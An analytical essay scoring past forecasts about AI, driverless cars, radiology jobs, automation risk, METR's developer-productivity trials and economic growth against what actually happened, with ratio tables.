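NDTV reported the January claim, which Musk made at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported the September claim. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) is the source for the August claim, and *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) is the source for the November announcement.

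By Musk's own account, the 2024 forecast came true about 11 months late. But it's hard to see how superintelligence could have arrived in November if AI was still a year or more from surpassing people in all fields in September. The claims aren't identical, and none includes a test. Judged by mathematics alone, AI arguably surpassed every human in September 2026, when it settled the Navier–Stokes problem, but it still can't do everything that a capable person can.

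Marcus belongs to the second group. At the end of 2024 he proposed ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could. In early September 2026 he judged that AI had met "approximately zero" of them. His own record on mathematics is poor, since he had called the idea of AI breakthroughs in the field "pure fantasy". But he made his view testable by twice offering Musk a million-dollar bet, and Musk didn't reply.

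The clearest sign of change bias in Musk's record is a second forecast that he repeats alongside the first. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass all of humanity combined in five years, and 21 months later, in January 2026, he still expected it to take about five years. He based the 2024 forecast on the rapid growth in computing hardware, which he put at a factor of ten every six to twelve months. If that growth continues as expected, the remaining wait should shrink. A constant wait can make sense when success depends on a lucky insight instead.

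### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called the first goal "plausible" in the announcement livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also wrote that the company might "totally fail".

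On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's written version of the goal had given a date and an amount of hardware, but no test for whether the goal had been met.

The published evidence is useful but incomplete. The agents' success rates, as judged by another AI system, rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. The agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. An intern can also need help, though, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' work. The claim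 seems fair if "intern" is meant in a weak sense, and in that sense the forecast was on time.

OpenAI has since softened the second goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts the original aim of a system that does research on its own with the company's newer talk of a "tandem" of people and machines. The softer goal is easier to reach by March 2028. The change may not mean that OpenAI expects slower progress, because Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an international body that could slow AI development.

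### Forecasts that were too cautious

In November 2025 OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". But in May 2026 one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture, and in September, at least 15 months before 2028, another solved a Millennium problem.

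When a forecaster is "pretty confident" that something will happen by a certain date, that date is later than their median estimate. Someone who is 90% sure of significant discoveries by 2028 may think they are more likely than not by 2027, and isn't wrong if they come in 2026. This is a defense of the second half of OpenAI's forecast but not of the first, which described what the company expected in 2026.

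Altman also says that he expected too little. In an interview with *TIME*, which Marcus quotes, he said that a year earlier he hadn't thought OpenAI was on a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", and that he now thinks it may happen. Marcus thinks this rewrites history, because about a year earlier Altman was saying that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since superintelligence is a much higher standard. But a forecaster's memory of having been cautious is weak evidence that he was. The November 2025 post is better evidence because OpenAI published it before the results came in.

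### Todd's rule of thumb

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders were the main group who had been too optimistic about AI, but "only a little". He estimated that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. The same ratio of actual to promised time can be calculated for each of the five statements. As with the change ratio, a value above 1 indicates change bias.

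| Statement | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | 3 to 6 months | At most 18 months at Anthropic | At most 3 to 6 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 months | About 17 months at OpenAI | 1.4 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | 31 months, by his own word | 1.5 |
| Altman: research intern | 11 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's measurements | 0.9 |
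| OpenAI: significant discoveries | 26 months or more | 10 months (Navier–Stokes) | 0.4 or less |

The rule holds only if the statements are interpreted in the speakers' favour. If Amodei meant the whole industry's code and Musk meant every kind of intellectual work, no one has shown that either event has happened, and their ratios are still rising. Demis Hassabis's hint in January 2025 that a Millennium problem might soon be solved also fits the rule, with a ratio of 1.1 (20 months instead of 18).

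These cases can't confirm the rule independently, because Todd drew it from the same period and probably had some of them in mind. He was looking back over 18 months of progress, so he couldn't have observed a longer delay for any promise made in that time. An upper limit of 18 months may partly reflect the length of the period.

For promises further ahead, it matters whether the rule is a multiplier or a fixed delay of up to a year. OpenAI allowed 29 months for its automated researcher. Adding a year gives a latest date of March 2029, while multiplying by three gives January 2033. The table has too little evidence to choose between the two. On the lenient readings, the delays were all about a year or less, apart from the early end of Amodei's range, but only one of the five statements was a forecast for more than two years ahead, and it was too cautious.

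### Private knowledge and incentives

One explanation for this record is that leaders know things that others don't. They see models months before release, know how much computing power their companies have ordered, and watch their staff use tools that aren't available to the public. If so, their forecasts are informative and slightly early. Their forecasts compare well with those of other groups, at least in mathematics. Hassabis's forecast for the Millennium problems was about two months too early, while the median forecast of AI researchers surveyed a month before he spoke was about 28 years too late.

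However, private knowledge doesn't seem to help AI companies forecast very far ahead. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, citing what "our research progress appears to indicate". Ten months later, its model solved a Millennium problem, which its researchers hadn't expected even when they gave the model the problem.

The other explanation is that leaders speak to investors and possible recruits, who are more interested in a company that is about to change the world. Morris points out that when Musk made his 2024 prediction, he was asking investors for billions of dollars for xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion. Morris adds that Musk's forecasts about his own products are often premature, as with the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late. Marcus says that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his share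 prices. *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025) reports that Altman set his research goals in the same week that OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

The timing is weak evidence, because these companies are nearly always raising money. Leaders also sometimes dampen expectations. In January 2025, within weeks of his prediction about agents, Altman responded to rumours that OpenAI was on the verge of superintelligence by telling fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

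Incentives can favour caution too. In the post that predicted very small discoveries, OpenAI also argued that AI at about that level should face minimal additional regulation, which is easier to argue if the next year looks uneventful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI in its stock market filing and tried to sound like a normal company to investors. But he also takes the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. So a leader's incentives depend on the audience and the subject, and don't always lead to change bias.

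A larger set of statements could help distinguish between the two explanations. If private knowledge matters most, leaders should be more accurate about their own company's next year than about the rest of the world, and more accurate than outsiders who made forecasts on the same day. If salesmanship matters most, errors should be larger when a company is about to sell shares, and vague claims should be bolder than ones that can be checked. Both explanations may be true, since a leader can know roughly what is coming and still choose the most exciting date that seems defensible.

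Statements about a company's own plans are goals as well as forecasts. Once Altman had announced the goal of building an AI research intern, OpenAI could move staff and computing power towards it. Reaching such a goal on time is evidence that the company can carry out a plan, but weaker evidence that its leaders can predict things they don't control.

### What hand-picked quotations leave out

AI Forecast Ledger describes its entries as the "loudest" predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, it graded four as failures, including the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The one success was a prediction about Olympiad gold by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made a bet on it.

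One correct prediction out of five is not a reliable estimate of how often AI leaders are right. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The larger problem is that they weren't chosen at random. Suppose that leaders make 200 checkable predictions and 120 come true, a success rate of 60%. A critic who remembers the 20 boldest might find that four came true, a rate of 20%, while a company's press office could choose a different 20 and report 95%. Both would be quoting the record accurately. The five statements in the table are a similarly selective sample, and even the cautious one is remembered only because later events made it look odd.

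Critics mostly quote the forecast from Amodei's talk that missed its deadline, but he made others that evening. One is hard to score. Another came true. He said that Anthropic might need its next level of safeguards, for models that could help an unskilled person make weapons of mass destruction, before the end of 2025, and Anthropic adopted them that May. He was also 70% to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, which nobody can score until 2027 at the earliest.

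A complete sample would have to start with everyone who held certain positions at AI companies on a set date, so that it includes leaders whose companies later failed. Researchers would then collect everything those people said in a fixed set of places, such as earnings calls, company blogs and full interview transcripts. News reports would be unsuitable because journalists pick out the boldest sentence. Marcus complains that journalists also seldom check that sentence against the speaker's record.

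The people who select the forecasts shouldn't know how events turned out, or they will notice the striking failures first. They would need a rule for repeated claims, since Musk's four dates could count as one forecast or four. They would also have to count unresolved forecasts, and write down what would settle each one before looking at the evidence.

Finally, they would have to assign probabilities to words such as "may". If a leader says that each of ten events "may" happen and three do, the forecasts are well calibrated if "may" means a 30% chance, but they have a change ratio of 3.3 (ten events predicted, three happened) if readers take every "may" as a promise.

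## Driverless cars and radiology

In the 2010s, technology and car companies made many forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive, and most of the dates they gave have passed. The best-known forecast about radiology came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Both cases are now standard examples of AI arriving later than promised, but in both, the forecasts were much less accurate about how widely people would use the technology than about what it could do.

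### Three different events

"Driverless cars by 2020" could mean that a car drives itself in good conditions, that a public service carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, or that driverless cars make a large share of trips.

Some experts expected driverless cars to arrive later than they did. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules for a computer. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven themselves 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. In 2015 a Google car drove a blind man through Austin with no one else in the car.

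Forecasts of a public service were somewhat too early. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google opened its first public trial to Phoenix residents in April 2017, with employees at the wheel. Its car project, by then a separate company called Waymo, offered the Phoenix public rides without them in October 2020. Brin was right if the trial with employees at the wheel counts. If only rides without them count, he was three years too early, and the service took 1.6 times as long as he had allowed.

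A forecaster who followed only such early milestones would have thought the technology was on schedule. The Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What’s Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* reports that three of its four questions about autonomous vehicles resolved in favour of fast progress. The fourth asked whether Google would announce public testing before 2017, and Google did so less than four months after the cutoff.

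Forecasts of large fleets and wide use did far worse.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None on sale by then |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | None; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none |
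| Boston Consulting Group, 2017 | A quarter of US miles could be in shared self-driving electric cars by 2030 | About 0.01% in late 2026 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Postponed; GM stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paying passengers in June 2025 |

Autonomous cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Even if that share doubled every year, it would not reach half until the middle of 2032, almost 16 years after Zimmer's forecast and about three times as long as he had allowed. Brin's public service took 1.6 times as long as he had allowed.

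The Boston Consulting Group forecast, which METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S* (2017) covered, is not due until 2030 but has little chance of coming true. In November 2026, Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million driverless miles a week. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so driverless mileage would have to double about every four months to reach a quarter of the total in 2030.

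These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how common such errors were. Musk also doesn't fully fit the pattern, because he predicted the first event too early as well. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not demonstrate such a drive.

### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo now runs the largest driverless service in the United States. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) reports that weekly rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. It isn't clear that Waymo is profitable yet. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

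Waymo's recent forecast looks too high. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. But in November 2026 a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", much as the company had in March. FutureSearch, which publishes AI-generated forecasts, estimates that the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000 and that Waymo will report about 650,000 early next year. Waymo's forecast implied a rise of 600,000 from the 400,000 weekly rides it reported in February. If FutureSearch is right, the actual rise will be about 250,000, which gives a change ratio of 2.4.

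FutureSearch's estimate relies partly on a 50% rise in Waymo's driverless miles since the second quarter, but miles are a poor guide to rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that Waymo's miles in California rose 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell 3%. Almost half of those miles were driven without a passenger. Rides recovered to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

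Safety problems and regulators account for part of the slowdown. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year, and its California rides dipped then. On 11 November the state restricted Waymo's freeway driving again. Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Within a week, the company had stopped freeway rides across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

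Earlier in the year, Waymo (2026) had reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Both findings can be true, because a car that is safer on average can still fail in ways a person seldom would, and a regulator may act on those failures regardless of the average. Since every Waymo car runs similar software, one such fault can also take the whole fleet off the freeway at once.

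Tesla started much later and is growing from a small base. When its robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with safety supervisors on board, Musk planned to have 500 there by the end of the year. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) found that only about 20 were running without a supervisor in June 2026. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, and Waymo had 577.

Six months later the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It included the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel that carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. The figure comes from a website that combines public data with sightings, and it may include cars with supervisors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20 in June. It is still only 0.13% of the million robotaxis that Musk had expected in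 2020.

### The share of American rides

In mid-2025, as part of its first set of questions, the LEAP panel forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. Panel members saw a figure of 0.27% for the end of 2024. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Superforecaster Dan Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

Mayland's forecasts are almost exactly what one gets by doubling the starting figure every year:

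0.27% × 2³ = 2.16%, and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.28%

Tripling 0.27% every year for three years gives the experts' median (0.27% × 3³ = 7.29%). Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, so the experts' forecast roughly extended the growth at the time. Mayland based his slower rate on Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs. He also thought that optimists gave too little weight to manufacturing, investment and the need to deal with new regulations "from city to city". He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

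So far his forecast looks better. Waymo was giving between 150,000 and 175,000 rides a week in late 2024. If it now gives 550,000 to 700,000 and the total number of ride-hailing trips hasn't changed, the autonomous share is about 1%. Doubling each year would have brought the share to 1.1% by the end of 2026, and tripling each year would have brought it to 2.4%. Reaching 7.3% in 2027 would take more than four million rides a week. Even reaching Mayland's 2.2% would take well over a million, and rides in California are now growing too slowly to double each year.

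Before settling on a number, Mayland imagined how he might be wrong. His forecast could be too low if regulators were relaxed and Musk turned existing Teslas into robotaxis all at once, or too high if an accident led to a backlash, since even one year without growth makes a large difference to a quantity that doubles annually. The events of 2026 were closer to the second case. Imagining that case doesn't seem to have made him overestimate its importance, whereas Tetlock's participants tended to overestimate the importance of scenarios of change after working through them.

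### Forecasts that may now be too slow

After years of missed dates, some forecasters may have become too cautious. The World Economic Forum (2025) expected robotaxis to operate in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Waymo already serves 15 cities and lists 15 more as next, and Chinese companies also run large services. Robotaxis could reach 40 cities years before 2035, although people may disagree about which cities have them "in large numbers".

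When US roads had just over 1,500 robotaxis, Goldman Sachs forecast about 35,000 in 2030. Waymo's recall filings of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, and adding Tesla's reported fleet gives almost 5,800. That total would have to grow by about 55% a year to reach 35,000 by the end of 2030. Waymo's fleet has recently grown more slowly than that and Tesla's much faster, so the forecast could turn out too high or too low.

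McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of people in the industry, found that their expected dates had slipped by one to two years since 2023. Respondents now expect large-scale use of robotaxis around the world in 2030. The slip is not much more than the time between the surveys, so the expected wait has hardly changed, even though Waymo's service grew severalfold in the meantime. That could be a sign of status quo bias, or the respondents may have been too optimistic in 2023.

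### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

On some narrow tasks, software came close to meeting Hinton's schedule. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women published in 2023, radiologists using AI found about 20% more breast cancers than those working in the usual way while doing 44% less reading, though at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

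The whole job of reading images is harder, because a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, including rare conditions that barely appear in a program's training data. Radiology's Last Exam, a test from September 2025, used 50 difficult cases collected by radiologists. Qualified radiologists gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 30% of the time. Google's Gemini 3, released two months later, scored 51%, more than the radiologists in training. If Hinton's claim about ability covered all kinds of images, it was wrong for 2021, but general models were improving fast by his later deadline.

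AI Forecast Ledger judges Hinton's forecast by employment instead and counts it as missed, because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the period starts two years before Hinton spoke. American radiologists also train for at least five years after medical school, so most who joined the workforce by 2021 had started training before his advice could have discouraged them. The Ledger also cites growth of 25.7% in the supply of radiologists between 2023 and 2055, but that figure is a forecast.

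Pay and vacancies are better evidence, since they respond more quickly to a fall in demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that radiology vacancy rates were at a record high and that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same decade, so most of that increase was inflation, but there is no sign of the collapse in demand that Hinton's advice implied.

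### What kept demand up

Radiologists do much more than interpret scans. A 2013 study of three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on tasks such as carrying out procedures, supervising scans, teaching, and discussing cases with other doctors.

This limits how much work even excellent software can remove. If AI halved the time spent reading, each scan would need 82% as much of a radiologist's time as before, assuming the other work grows in line with the number of scans. A 22% increase in scans would then keep every radiologist busy. If AI did all of the reading, it would take a 56% increase. Scan numbers have already been rising as populations age and doctors order more imaging. Faster reading encourages doctors to order still more.

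The law also keeps physicians involved. US rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, generally pays for readings by physicians but not by software. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for mistakes in it. A hospital that let software report on its own would have to find someone else to accept that liability, and some malpractice insurers exclude claims about diagnoses made by AI alone.

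Payment rules can also speed up adoption. In the early 2000s Medicare began paying extra when clinics used an older kind of software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and most clinics adopted it. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that the software had not made readings more accurate. Adoption usually lags behind what a technology can do, but in this case it came first.

Hinton has partly withdrawn the forecast. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This reasonably defends his claim about deep learning but not his advice, which was about how many radiologists hospitals would need. If US programmes had stopped taking trainees after his talk, five classes, or more than 5,000 radiologists, would now be missing from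 a profession that already has too few.

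## Jobs, productivity and economic growth

In *The Future of Employment*, Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) scored 702 US occupations by how easily computers could take them over. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, and newspapers and governments have quoted the figure ever since.

### What the 47% meant

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the occupations they felt surest about. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings of each job in a US government database, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable, and they counted 70% or more as high risk.

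Frey and Osborne set a loose deadline, writing that high-risk jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means some time between 2023 and 2033. They also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that number would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their 47% figure was therefore a forecast of what computers could do, but most people who quoted it treated it as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne encouraged this reading a little by adding that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

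The number also depends heavily on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated that 64% of jobs would be at high risk with a cutoff of 50%, and 31% with a cutoff of 90%. They also doubt the labels in the model's training data. The researchers judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks of 37 of the 70 occupations, including accountants and auditors, if enough data were available. But accountants interview staff, interpret results and design record-keeping systems, and no machine could do all of that in 2013. Coelli and Borland suspect that technology experts tend to overrate the effects of technology, which would be change bias in the labels.

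### What happened to the occupations

The US economy added 16 million jobs between 2013 and 2022, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2022). That rules out the popular version of the forecast, at least for its first nine years. But it is little evidence about the accuracy of the risk scores, because high-risk occupations could have shrunk while others grew.

Coelli and Borland made the fairer comparison. From 2013 to 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full range of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, since occupations with higher probabilities grew significantly more slowly. But the probabilities added no predictive power once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, a simple classification economists already used.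 The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked a later period, 2019 to 2024. These are some of the occupations they matched to the 2013 scores.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
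| Models | 98% | +131% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 93% | +28% |
| Roofers | 90% | +5% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | +4% |

On average, employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. The high-risk group fell less than the moderate-risk group largely because it includes fashion models. Without them, its average would also be about −6%. These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of its size, and cover only 70 of the 702 occupations, chosen because today's AI models are either unusually useful for them or of unusually little use. The results are consistent with the scores containing some information, but the pandemic also occurred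 in the middle of the period.

The pattern of scores across occupations has held up less well than the average score. Frey and Osborne named three obstacles that would hold automation back for a decade or two: perception and handling of objects, creativity, and social intelligence. Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since weakened all three, and that writing, editing and programming are now among the work most exposed to it. The model's scores also didn't reflect the first obstacle consistently. Coelli and Borland found that the model tended to give higher probabilities to jobs that need more manual dexterity, probably because those jobs also tend to need less creativity and social skill. The 2013 scores therefore overstated change in physical work and probably understated it in writing and mathematics, although AI has not eliminated either occupation. Mathematicians' employment did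 fall, but before AI could do research mathematics.

Other writers on automation instead named a few at-risk jobs as examples. In 2022, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected these examples and compared employment growth in those jobs before and after the AI advances of the 2010s. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses.

### Forecasts of a randomised trial

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment are hard to score, even afterwards, because employment depends on so many other things. A METR trial in early 2025 avoided this problem by measuring AI's effect directly, and METR had asked for forecasts of the result.

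Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The measured effect of AI on completion time is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, after adjusting for task difficulty.

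AI made the work 19% slower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

| Forecaster | Forecast change in time | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Economists (34) | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts (54) | −38% | 57 |
| The programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 |
| The programmers, looking back afterwards | −20% | 39 |
| No-change forecast | 0% | 19 |

Every group got the direction wrong, so the change ratios are negative and the no-change forecast was much more accurate than all of theirs. The experts were wrong even though they had received a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accuracy. The programmers knew their own work best and came closest, but after weeks of using the tools they still believed that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64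 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

The experts' forecasts were reasonable given the research available to them. Earlier trials had found that AI saved time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 96 Google engineers, found that AI shortened a complex task by about 21%. But most earlier studies used artificial tasks or counted output, such as lines of code. METR's programmers were working on projects that averaged more than a million lines, and they already had a close knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and repairing the rest. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners, small projects or later models. Even if the true saving had been 21%, as in the Google trial, the economists' forecast would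 have been nearly double the actual figure.

### The follow-up in 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save the returning programmers 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The estimate for the new programmers was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals include zero effect.

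METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some programmers refused to join a study that would forbid it for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted to leaving out work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took.

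*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, puts the time saving at 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. So the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

If AI was saving the returning programmers about 18% of their time by late 2025, the 24% that programmers had forecast in the first trial was too high by a third. That is a smaller error than the first trial suggests, but the evidence for this is weak because the second experiment couldn't measure the people and tasks that mattered most.

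By mid-2026, some estimates were far higher. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to estimate the effect on research and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but in METR's first trial, when programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for work of the same expected length and still took longer to finish.

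### Young workers and Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. He also suggested that it could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That period ends in May 2030, so the forecast is still open. Because he said "could", the forecast would not be strictly refuted even if unemployment stayed below 10% until then.

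The evidence so far on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations rose, so firms may have been keeping fewer but more experienced people. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI, which suggests that something other than AI may have caused it. Two other studies found that wages in exposed sectors hadn't fallen and that the overall mix of occupations was fairly stable.

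A 13% relative fall is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, and part of it could be young people taking other work. Broady and colleagues found that total employment in the occupations where AI is most useful grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024. But their data end before coding agents became common, and total employment can grow while employment among young people falls.

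Official projections show much smaller job losses than Amodei's forecast. BLS expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 3.9% between 2024 and 2034, a loss of about 760,000. Its projection covers workers of every age and a narrower set of occupations than Amodei's, so both forecasts could in principle be right. But if half of the entry-level jobs disappear by 2030, BLS will almost certainly have underestimated the decline.

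### Growth forecasts that nobody can score yet

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about the future of the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5% in 2030. This is close to recent growth but higher than typical government and private forecasts of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

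The economists made this forecast while expecting substantial progress in AI. They thought it 61% likely that by 2030 AI would have made at least "moderate" progress, which includes doing almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists their reasons for expecting so little growth despite this progress: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, the population is ageing, and some services will still need people.

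Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in 2050. That would be the fastest sustained growth since the 1990s, but far below the explosive growth some AI researchers predict. The economists are very unsure, with 80% intervals from 1% to 7%. In the same scenario, they expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. They forecast unemployment of about 6%, well below Amodei's range. Part of that gap may arise because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

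Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the economy came from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. Faster AI progress than expected therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Karger and colleagues also collect other forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expect a very small effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility of growth far faster than any in recent history.

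| Forecast | Size | Earliest date for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Survey medians | Growth of 2.5% a year | After 2030 |
| Acemoglu | AI adds 0.07 points a year to productivity growth | Mid-2030s |
| Penn Wharton | AI makes GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 | After 2035 |
| OECD | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth | Mid-2030s |
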